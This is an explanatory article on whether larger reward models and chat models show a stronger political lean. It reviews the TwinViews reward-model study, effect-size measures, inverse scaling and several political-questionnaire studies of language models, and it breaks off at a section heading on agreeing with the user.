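# Do larger reward models absorb political ideology more strongly?

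## What is a reward model, and what counts as an ideological pattern in one?

A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a single number scoring how good a piece of text is. Chatbot companies usually train one on the choices of people who see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The scores then guide the chatbot's training. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one stage in a longer sequence of training steps, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

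A reward model will score any text, including political statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that reward models tend to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and that the gap is usually wider in larger models. This somewhat resembles motivated numeracy, the disputed claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their political side and so end up further apart. It is unclear whether the trend in reward models is real, what could produce it, and whether the resemblance to people is more than verbal. The answers depend heavily on what "more ideological" means, because the phrase can describe several quantities that change independently.

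### From language model to score

An ordinary language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It first turns the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into the probabilities. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single score.

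Everything below that last layer is unchanged at the start, so the reward model begins with whatever its base model, the language model it is built from, learned from predicting text. Often the base model has already been tuned somewhat to follow instructions. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

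The next step is to collect comparisons between responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training target is noisy. On more than a quarter of pairs, a second contractor would have picked the other response.

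The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If text A has score $r_A$ and text B has score $r_B$, the chance that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 0.5, $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.61, and the chance comes to 1/1.61, or about 62%. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

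Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human's choice. In the worked case, the penalty is 0.47 if the human chose A and 0.97 if the human chose B, so the unexpected choice has about twice the penalty and moves the parameters further.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Detecting a political pattern therefore requires comparing the scores of left-leaning statements with those of right-leaning ones.

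Developers train a chatbot by having the reward model score its answers to sample prompts. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, but within that limit, any trait that raises the scores, including a political slant, can become more common in its answers.

### Lean, polarization and constraint

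Political lean is the simplest of the three things people might mean by an ideological pattern. It is the average margin by which a model scores one side's statements above matched statements from the other side. Fulay and colleagues measured it with TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one kind of pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more business regulation to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning statement calls for less to promote innovation and growth. A model leans left if the left-leaning statements score higher on average across the set.

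Polarization is about the distance between opinions, and DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, distinguished it from the balance of opinion. A whole country can move left while its two parties stay as far apart as before. The paper describes four forms of polarization: opinions spread out, opinions cluster at two poles, opinions on different issues become linked, and opinions become linked to social identities such as party or religion. Researchers who ask whether knowledgeable people are more divided by party mean something close to the last form, the distance between two groups' positions.

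A single reward model can't be polarized in that sense because it has one set of scores and no groups. To find polarization, one would need at least two sets, such as one from a reward model trained on Democrats' choices and another from a model trained on Republicans' choices.

Ideological constraint is how well a position on one issue predicts positions on others. The idea comes from Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which gave the example that an American who opposed expanding Social Security was probably also against federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. Very few of these links are logically necessary. Converse argued that people mostly absorb "what goes with what" from others, often without learning why. He assessed constraint through the correlations between people's answers to survey questions, as Coppock and Green (2022) note.

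Constraint can be absent even where opinions are extreme. DiMaggio and colleagues imagined a population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses which extreme by coin flip. Each issue splits the population in two, yet no lasting camps can form, because people who disagree on one issue are as likely as not to agree on the next. Constraint can also exist without extreme opinions. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) describes a population in which half the people prefer green and half yellow, and half prefer circles and half triangles. If the two preferences are unrelated, all four combinations are equally common. If they line up perfectly, only green with circles and yellow with triangles remain, although a poll on color or shape alone would give the same result in both cases.

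DiMaggio and Baldassarri, with their co-authors, count constraint as one aspect of polarization. But separating the two is useful for language models, because a model could learn from its training text which opinions tend to go together without scoring one set higher than the other.

Lean, polarization, and constraint can change separately, as an invented example shows. The example has four judges, who could be people or reward models, split evenly between two camps. Each judge has a numerical position on taxes and another on guns, positive for the left and negative for the right. Lean is the average of all eight positions. Polarization is the distance between the two camps' averages. Constraint is the correlation between positions on taxes and positions on guns across the four judges.

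| Taxes, guns | Camp 1, first judge | Camp 1, second judge | Camp 2, first judge | Camp 2, second judge | Lean | Polarization | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, −2 | −2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only lean rises | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only polarization rises | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, −4 | −4, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Only constraint rises | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

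In the second row, everyone moves one point left. In the third, everyone moves further in the direction they already leaned. In the last row, the camps' averages haven't changed, but you can now predict a judge's view on guns from their view on taxes.

Lean and constraint are harder to separate in a single reward model. Suppose a small model scores the left-leaning statement higher on six topics out of ten, and a large one does so on all ten, by similar margins. The large model's lean is both bigger and more consistent across topics. That consistency is the closest thing to constraint that one set of scores can show. An average over all topics would not distinguish this change from a uniform shift to the left.

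### Putting a number on the gap

Raw score gaps are hard to compare across reward models, because one model may spread its scores over a wide range and another over a narrow one. Fulay and colleagues therefore divided the gap by the spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score of left statements} - \text{mean score of right statements}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The pooled standard deviation is a combined measure of how widely scores vary within each of the two groups. Statisticians call d an effect size. If left-leaning statements average 0.8, right-leaning ones average 0.3 and the pooled standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. Assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a randomly drawn left-leaning statement would outscore a randomly drawn right-leaning one about 64% of the time. (This is a different quantity from the 62% above, which was the predicted chance that a human judge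 prefers one particular text to another.)

By convention, a difference of 0.8 counts as large. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes differences of 0.40 to 0.43 as medium.

d can be misread because it rises both when the gap between the averages widens and when the spread shrinks. With the same two averages and a pooled standard deviation of 0.5, d would be 1. It also ignores the matching of statements by topic, so it can be small even when the left-leaning statement scores higher in every pair. For example, if that statement always scores exactly 0.1 higher than its counterpart, but scores vary from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 1, d is only 0.1.

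### What "amplifies" has to mean

A reward model's size usually means its number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of about 350 million to 70 billion, with larger models generally doing better on text unlike their training data. The gains can be modest. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. Doubling the model size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the training data added about 1.1.

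So parameter count is a rough and sometimes poor measure of capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks. The same researchers found that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

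In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) preferred to track total training computation, which predicts performance better than model size does. They warned that even this measure can mislead when the models come from different families, because developers train models of the same size on different amounts of text.

The claim that larger reward models amplify ideology is falsifiable only if it means that the pattern grows when size alone changes. Testing it requires models that share the same pretraining text, preference data and training procedure, and that score the same statements. Comparing finished reward models of different sizes from different makers doesn't meet that standard, since the larger ones may also have been trained on different judges' preferences.

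Christian and colleagues ran this kind of controlled comparison for model family rather than size. They trained reward models from a Llama base model and a Gemma base model, using identical preference data and settings. The preference data therefore could not explain why the two reward models ranked words about achievement and words about relationships differently. A test of scale would use base models from one family and vary the parameter count.

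Fulay and colleagues called their trend inverse scaling, a term for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues define it as performance that falls as the model gets better at predicting text, its original training objective. Their public contest for examples awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. In one winning task, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a typo. Small models usually copy it faithfully, while larger ones more often correct it, apparently because they predict the usual wording more strongly. Another proposed cause, more relevant to politics, is that larger models may be better at imitating undesirable patterns in their training text.

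Later writers have broadened the term "inverse scaling". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies it both to worse performance and to stronger biases. The second use needs more care, because calling a trend "worse" presupposes a right answer. McKenzie and colleagues had crowd workers check the answers for this reason, remarking that a quiz with its true and false labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling. The question of whether to regulate businesses more or less has no answer key. Researchers can measure a growing lean without one, but to call it a growing error they must assume that the correct gap between left and right statements is zero, or at least smaller than the one observed.

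Such trends also don't have to continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that six of the eleven prize-winning tasks reversed direction once researchers tested large enough models. A political lean that grows across three sizes of reward model could keep growing at a fourth, larger size, level off, or shrink.

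## Do larger reward models favour left-leaning statements more strongly?

Larger reward models mostly favoured left-leaning statements more strongly in the only study to test this directly. Fulay and colleagues found that the lean grew with size across three public reward models, and usually across reward models they trained themselves. But neither comparison isolates the effect of size, and nobody appears to have repeated either one on newer models.

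Earlier work had found that base models start out further to the right and move left during the training that turns them into chatbots. That training often targets helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was hard to tell which goal caused the shift. Fulay and colleagues, who did not set out to study size, first checked whether ordinary reward models already lean left, then trained new ones on truthfulness alone.

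### Where the test statements came from

The researchers built TwinViews by repeatedly asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for 50 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair with a topic label. Many of the 13,855 pairs make similar points in slightly different words, so the dataset contains far fewer separate disagreements than pairs. According to the paper, the researchers also told the model to keep the two statements in each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in the appendix doesn't include that instruction.

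In some pairs, the two statements match closely in tone. For example, one calls for a legal mandate for paid family leave, and the other would leave it to employers. Other pairs differ in tone as well as politics. On clean energy, the left-leaning statement is about new jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is about distorted markets and wasted taxes. A reward model that scores cheerful sentences above complaints would favour the left-leaning statement in that pair even if it had learned nothing about energy policy.

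Two authors read random samples and found no statement that lacked a political position or was assigned to the wrong side. The team then used Gemma-2B-instruct, a small Google model, to classify every statement as liberal or conservative. For left-leaning statements, it gave "liberal" an average probability of 0.81. For right-leaning ones, it gave "conservative" only 0.65 and "liberal" 0.30. This may be partly because some statements make a conservative point in progressive-sounding language, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values. Such wording would tend to shrink the measured lean.

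A more serious worry is that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements for both sides. If it writes more fluently or persuasively for the left, the reward models could be responding to the quality of the writing. Larger reward models might also be better at detecting such differences, in which case the gap would grow with model size even if political preference did not. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written statements can carry biases from the prompt and the model that wrote them, but they used them because large sets of matched political pairs are scarce.

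### Three public reward models

The three public reward models came from different projects. OpenAssistant's had a few hundred million parameters, RAFT's had 3 billion, and UltraRM had 13 billion. All three gave left-leaning statements higher average scores, and the effect size d rose from the smallest model to the largest.

The researchers picked these models because they differ in size, training data and method, so a lean common to all three would probably appear in other models too. Those differences strengthen the evidence for a shared lean but weaken the evidence that it grows with size. UltraRM learned partly from ratings that GPT-4 produced, whereas RAFT's model learned from Anthropic's collection of human choices. OpenAssistant's model is designed to read a whole text at once, while the other two are built to predict the next word. Any of these differences, rather than size, could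 explain why the larger models lean further left. Chance could also explain it, since three models can be ranked in only six orders, and one of those is a steady rise with size. The paper cautions that the data and training methods differ.

### Reward models that learned only true from false

The second experiment comes closer to a controlled test. Fulay and colleagues started with the 160-million, 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of base models whose developers published the training text. They turned each into a reward model using pairs of true and false statements, without any human preferences.

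The pairs came from four datasets:

- FEVER has claims based on Wikipedia, many of them about actors, musicians and films.
- SciQ has science questions. In one pair, the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation (true) or from pollution (false).
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite a false answer, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror.
- The last dataset has 4,000 simple statements that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini, such as that orangutans are great apes (true) or that Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun (false). They checked several hundred by hand and judged 90–95% to be objectively true or false.

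The researchers trained models of three sizes on four datasets. They trained each of the twelve combinations five times, using a different 80% of the data each time, and then used the trained models to score the TwinViews statements. A model that had learned only to recognize facts about films or the ozone layer should not have scored one side's policies higher than the other's.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher average scores. If each combination were an independent coin flip, 11 or more would favour the left about 0.3% of the time. The true probability is higher because the combinations aren't independent: all twelve share a family of base models and a set of test statements. Still, the result is hard to dismiss as noise. The gap also usually grew with model size, though not on every dataset.

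### Two checks for a hidden cause

The researchers found little political content in the four truthfulness datasets that could explain the left-leaning preference. They had GPT-4 suggest keywords for a standard list of policy topics, searched the datasets for those keywords, and read every match. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ had 35 examples about the environment, and FEVER had 10 about politicians. Very few examples leaned either way. One that arguably did was a SciQ question whose correct answer is that human actions are to blame for recent global warming. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 examined 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little.

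The researchers removed the political examples before training and the lean still appeared, so openly political examples can't account for most of it. Their search for political examples could not detect subtler links, such as scientific facts that one party accepts more readily than the other. It also did not cover what the Pythia models had already learned about politics from their original training text.

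The other check was whether style could explain the lean. If false statements contained "not" more often than true ones, and right-leaning statements contained it more often than left-leaning ones, a reward model could lean left just by giving lower scores to sentences with "not" in them. To test for this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model on each dataset and used it to score TwinViews. This kind of model only counts how often words and sequences of up to three words occur in true and in false statements. If it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, differences in wording would be a likely cause.

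The researchers concluded that style may be the best explanation for the lean on the machine-written facts. That leaves three datasets as evidence of something deeper than style. On those three, the word counts had no clear relationship to the direction or size of the Pythia models' lean.

This rules out the crudest stylistic explanation but not style in general, because a word-counting model can't carry a pattern over to new vocabulary. Many of FEVER's falsehoods are sweeping or restrictive, such as claims that a person "refused" to direct anything, is "incapable" of being a musician, or has "only ever" been an author. Some right-leaning statements in TwinViews are restrictive too, including one that marriage should only be between a man and a woman. A language model might learn that restrictive claims tend to be false and apply that to politics, even where the two sets of sentences share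 almost no phrases. This is speculation, but neither check would have detected this effect.

In an interview for *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Fulay gave two possible explanations. Perhaps no dataset is fully objective, or perhaps the models already connect truth with certain political views and the extra training strengthens the connection.

### Which topics the lean comes from

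An average over all of TwinViews can hide large differences between topics, so Fulay and colleagues also ran two regressions, one for the public reward models and one for the Pythia models. Each regression predicts a statement's score from the model that scored it, the statement's topic, its political side, and the combination of topic and side.

Their table of results is easy to misread. It has one number for political side, called the main effect, and a separate adjustment for each topic. Negative numbers favor the left. For the public models, the main effect is −0.516, meaning that right-leaning statements score about half a point lower before any adjustment for topic. To get the gap on a particular topic, you have to add the two:

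$$\text{gap on a topic} = \text{main effect} + \text{topic adjustment}$$

For climate change, the total is −0.516 − 0.855 = −1.371, a strong lean to the left. For taxation, it is −0.516 + 0.641 = +0.125, a slight lean to the right. Immigration leans left, with a total of −0.349, even though its adjustment is +0.167, so the adjustment alone doesn't give the direction. The table's caption nonetheless describes topics with positive adjustments as ones where conservative statements score higher.

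Here are the totals for some of the 15 topics. The main effect for the Pythia models is −0.050.

| Topic | Public models: adjustment | Public models: total gap | Pythia models: adjustment | Pythia models: total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.855 | −1.371 | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −0.843 | −1.359 | +0.037 | −0.013 |
| Labor unions | −0.153 | −0.669 | −0.182 | −0.232 |
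| Healthcare | −0.028 | −0.544 | +0.067 | +0.017 |
| Death penalty | +0.033 | −0.483 | +0.201 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | +0.167 | −0.349 | −0.051 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.125 | +0.081 | +0.031 |

The public models lean left on 14 of the 15 topics. The exception is taxation, where the gap is about the size of its margin of error. If the regression used the standard coding, the gap's standard error is about 0.12. The public models lean clearly left on the death penalty. The paper describes the lean as weakest or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty, but for the death penalty that is true only of the Pythia models.

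The Pythia models are more mixed. They lean left on average, but the direction varies by topic. They lean left on ten topics and right on five, and several of the gaps are close to zero. Their largest lean to the left is on labor unions, which have no obvious connection to science questions or film trivia, and their largest to the right is on the death penalty.

The two sets of totals are not on the same scale, so the larger numbers for the public models don't show a stronger lean. Even within one set, the regression pools raw scores from models that may use very different ranges. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared scores for sentences that differ only in whether a pronoun is male or female. The average difference per occupation, ignoring direction, was about 27 points in one reward model and 0.002 in another. When a regression pools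 models with such different ranges, the one with the widest range can dominate the result. The regressions also have no term for how the lean changes with size, so they neither support nor undermine the trend.

### How much of the trend is due to size?

The Pythia experiment avoids the worst problem with the public models, since each comparison uses one family of base models and one truthfulness dataset. But the training method differed between sizes. Fulay and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the 160-million-parameter model. For the two larger models they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The two methods can change a model in different ways, so any difference between the smallest model and the others could come from the method. Only the comparison between the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models varies size alone,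 and the larger of these is about two and a half times the size of the smaller.

Another difficulty is that the paper reports d for the public models but plots average scores for the Pythia models, and those averages depend on the range of each model's scores.

An invented example shows how that could mislead. Suppose a small model scores true statements 0.5 points above false ones on average, and a larger, more accurate model scores them 2 points above. Suppose also that a tenth of this difference carries over to politics in both models, giving a gap between left and right of 0.05 points in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. If the large model's political scores are also four times as spread out, d is identical. The large model would seem to lean four times as far, although left and right scores overlap equally in both models. This is a realistic concern because the Bradley–Terry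 training loss keeps falling as a model pushes the scores of true and false statements further apart. Reporting d for all twelve combinations would show whether this happened.

Three sizes are also too few to tell whether the lean grows steadily with size or appears somewhere between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and then stays flat, which would have quite different implications. The largest model in the whole study has 13 billion parameters, while reward models with 70 billion were already in use by 2024.

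The evidence for a left lean in these reward models is therefore fairly good. The lean appeared in all three public models and in 11 of the 12 Pythia combinations, despite very different training data. The evidence that size increases the lean is much weaker. One comparison uses models that differ in too many other ways, and the other has only one step that changes only size. The trend could easily be real, but I would not be surprised if a careful repetition found that it was smaller or levelled off.

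### Later studies of reward models

The closest later study, Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), addresses a different question. It compared seven open reward models from 2023 with the opinions of different groups of people. Some of these opinions came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 Pew Research survey questions with Americans' answers. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population divided among the answers.

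Elle then measured how far those percentages were from the answers of a group, such as Democrats or people over 65. For questions with ordered answers, the distance is how far the model's percentages would have to move along the scale to match the group's. For example, a question might have four answers, from "very good" to "very bad". If the model puts 100% on the first answer and the group puts 100% on the second, the distance is one step out of a possible three, and the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A perfect match gives 1. Elle averaged the alignment over all questions.

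The reward models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They aligned less well with groups with more extreme political views than with, for example, people who identified with neither major party. These results don't look like a simple lean to the left. The group rankings were similar for all seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties.

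This doesn't contradict Fulay and colleagues, because alignment with a group depends on more than political direction. The range of a model's scores also affects the percentages they convert to. If two answers score 1.0 and 0.9, the percentages are about 52 and 48. If they score 10 and 9, the percentages are 73 and 27, although the ratio of the scores is the same. A model with a narrow range will therefore tend to resemble any group whose members disagree among themselves, whatever its politics. That could partly explain why groups with strong, uniform views scored poorly on alignment.

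Elle did not analyze size. The closest comparison is between two OpenAssistant reward models that started from Pythia models of different sizes. On PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had an alignment of 0.833 and the 6.9-billion-parameter model had 0.930. This score measures how closely a model resembles all the participants together, not whether it favours the left or the right. The models' names also indicate that the smaller one was trained for 2.5 passes through the data and the larger for one.

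UltraRM appears in both studies. It was the largest of the three public models that Fulay and colleagues tested and had the strongest left lean. Elle tested it on StereoSet, where a model chooses between a stereotype about a social group, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. UltraRM consistently scored the stereotypes highest, the reverse of what one would expect if it had absorbed progressive attitudes as a package. A left lean on policy statements may not extend to other attitudes people associate with the left.

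Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models on stereotypes, safety and ethics, but they didn't measure political lean either. Reward models with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model quality, more often avoided racial and religious stereotypes, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. When the researchers compared models only with others from the same base-model family, both correlations fell to about zero. The overall trend had appeared because some families did better on both measures. The three public reward models in the 2024 study each have a different base model, so differences between families could also explain their trend.

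Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that small changes in format could reverse a result. In about 59% of pairs, one reward model gave a higher score to the sentence that went against a stereotype. That figure dropped to about 45% when they added an instruction to continue the text. Fulay and colleagues reported no comparable test for TwinViews, so it is unclear how much the political lean depends on how the statements were presented.

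*From Constitutions to Control* (late 2026) uses 2,000 questions on 25 political topics, with lean scored from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative), to test whether changing the weights in a reward model can shift a chatbot's politics. Its three base models have 12, 14 and 20 billion parameters, but they come from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, and each reward model learned from preferences supplied by its own base model, so the effect of size again can't be separated from these other differences. Christian and colleagues found a value difference that mostly widened with model size, but it was between "freedom" and "love" in the word probabilities of chat models, not between left and right.

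As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the TwinViews test on current reward models, or a study that measures political lean across many sizes of one reward-model family. Suitable models exist, including the InternLM2 reward models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, which were released partly to support research on how reward models change with size.

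## Do larger language models lean further when they answer political questions?

Larger language models lean further on some tests, but other tests show no trend or the opposite one. Researchers have put political questions to far more chat models than reward models, so there is more evidence here, but it is less direct evidence about reward models. A chat model writes or picks an answer instead of scoring someone else's text, and developers often train it to avoid taking sides. A larger chat model could therefore give more balanced answers even if a reward model built from the same base model leaned further left.

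### German voting advice

The best-known evidence for a trend comes from the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education updates before major elections. Users answer yes, neutral or no to 38 political statements, and the site compares their answers with the parties' official positions.

Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the statements for that year's European election to five open models. They began each model's answer for it ("My opinion in one word:") to discourage evasive replies. When asked in German, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 agreed 88% with the Greens and 21% with the far-right AfD. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed 30% with the AfD. The smallest Llama 2 model answered "Neutral" so often in English that the party-matching site could not match it to any party.

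Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, repeated the exercise with seven models and the statements for the 2025 federal election. They coded yes as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2, and calculated a model's agreement with each party as

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left[1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|A_s - B_s|\right]$$

where $A_s$ is the party's answer to statement s, $B_s$ is the model's, and N is 38. Matching answers count as 1, opposite answers as 0, and a neutral answer paired with a yes or no as one half. The researchers then imagined a parliament that gives each party seats in line with the model's agreement with it, and took the average position of those seats:

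$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i p_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is a party's number of seats and $p_i$ is its position, from −1 for the Left party to +1 for the AfD. A θ of −0.2 is a lean of 20% to the left.

The lean averaged 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. The models' order by lean matched their order by size. Other factors had smaller effects. Switching between German and English moved a model's score by 3.5 percentage points on average, and the Llama 3 models leaned about 3 points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size.

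Exler and colleagues spaced the parties evenly in the order in which they sit in the Bundestag. This puts the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at exactly 0 and the Christian Democrats at +0.5, although the paper describes the Greens as centre-left. Suppose a model agrees 80% with the Left party, 75% with the Social Democrats, 80% with the Greens, 50% with the Christian Democrats and 35% with the AfD. Its lean is about 18%. If its agreement with the Greens rose to 100% and nothing else changed, its lean would fall to 17%, because the extra seats would all be at the centre point. The largest Llama 3 model agreed very strongly with the Greens in the earlier study, so the scale probably understates the trend.

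Neutral answers are a bigger problem, because a model that always answers "Neutral" gets 50% agreement with every party that took a definite position and so lands near the centre. In the earlier study, the smaller models were often neutral in English, while the largest Llama 3 model was never neutral in either language. Some of the apparent shift to the left could therefore come from larger models answering "Neutral" less often. How often a model does so can also depend on the language. S1, one of the 32-billion-parameter models, answered "Neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English.

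Seven models is also a very small sample. The two with 32 billion parameters come from different makers than the rest and were trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Only the two pairs of Llama models allow a comparison of sizes within one series.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) adds some support from a different questionnaire, the Political Compass, which places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. Among newer instruction-tuned models, larger ones scored closer to the libertarian left. The study used 14 languages and 11 wordings of every statement, so the result is less likely to come from a single phrasing.

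Features of the quiz other than the wording of its statements also affect the results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sampled 300 versions of the quiz, varying features such as the instructions, the language and the order of the answer options. Most models still scored on the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly affected their scores. A difference between two sizes of model under one set of instructions might shrink or grow under another.

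### Wider comparisons find no steady trend

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tested 43 models from 19 families on American survey questions and found no significant relationship between size and political lean. They asked each question ten times and sorted the answers on divisive topics such as abortion and immigration into pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral. Their score combines the direction of the answers with their consistency:

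$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{Dem}} - N_{\text{Rep}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 3}\right)$$

H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how scattered they are. It is 0 if a model always gives the same type of answer and about 1.58 if its answers split evenly among the three types. A model that gives 70% Democratic, 20% neutral and 10% Republican answers has a directional lean of 0.6, but its final score is 0.16 because its answers vary. A model that always gives the Democratic answer scores 1.

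Makers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so Peng and colleagues could test the effect of size only on the open models, which had between 2 and 176 billion parameters. They also lost information by grouping the scores into three categories (centre-right, centre-left and left-leaning) before running the regression. With around 30 models from many makers, they could easily have missed a modest trend.

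The study found no correlation between size and political lean, but its individual results are more informative. The model furthest to the right, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, scored −0.39. The 9-billion-parameter version scored −0.37, so tripling the size barely changed the score. InternLM2.5, a Chinese model with 20 billion parameters, got the maximum left-leaning score of 1.00. The differences between Gemma and InternLM had a far larger effect than tripling Gemma's size.

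The pattern is different again for news summaries. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 models equal numbers of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets and asked for a summary. A separate language model trained to recognize political slant in news estimated how much of each summary was left, center and right. A balanced summary would have about a third of each.

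| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 45.6% | 5.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

Larger Gemma 3 models generally leaned further right, but the 4-billion-parameter model leaned further right than the 12-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3, the gap between left and right barely changed from the smallest model to the largest. Qwen2.5 moved away from the left with size, and its largest model moved toward the centre and right.

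These comparisons stay within model families, but they measure which parts of the articles a model keeps and how it rewords them, rather than its opinions. The slant detector may also respond to style. It rated ten of the 13 models as producing more right-leaning than left-leaning text, although questionnaires often find the reverse. If the detector tends to classify condensed news prose as right-leaning, a difference in writing style between model sizes could look like a difference in politics.

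### The lean can change with the test

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to two kinds of political question. Smartvote, the Swiss counterpart of the Wahl-O-Mat, asks about policy proposals such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. Barmettler then asked eight leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums, based on a short official summary of each proposal.

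For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between a party's place on the left–right scale and the model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from the leftmost party to the rightmost. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referendums than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right Liberals was 6 points lower. On the referendums, most models agreed more with a centrist party than with any other.

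This may have little to do with ideology. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate, 91% and 94%. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that usually votes no will seem to move away from them. The answer format also changed, from four options to two. Barmettler argues that this could lower agreement overall but could not reverse the pattern.

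Models can still lean politically when they are asked about concrete decisions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real votes in parliaments and found that leading models were left-leaning or centrist and clearly biased against right-wing conservative parties.

Barmettler didn't analyze model size, but the result matters for studies that do. If larger models agree more with progressive principles and are also more cautious about specific proposals, a questionnaire would show the left lean growing with size, but a set of referendums might not. Nobody seems to have tested several sizes of one model on both.

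### Agreeing with the user is a separate habit

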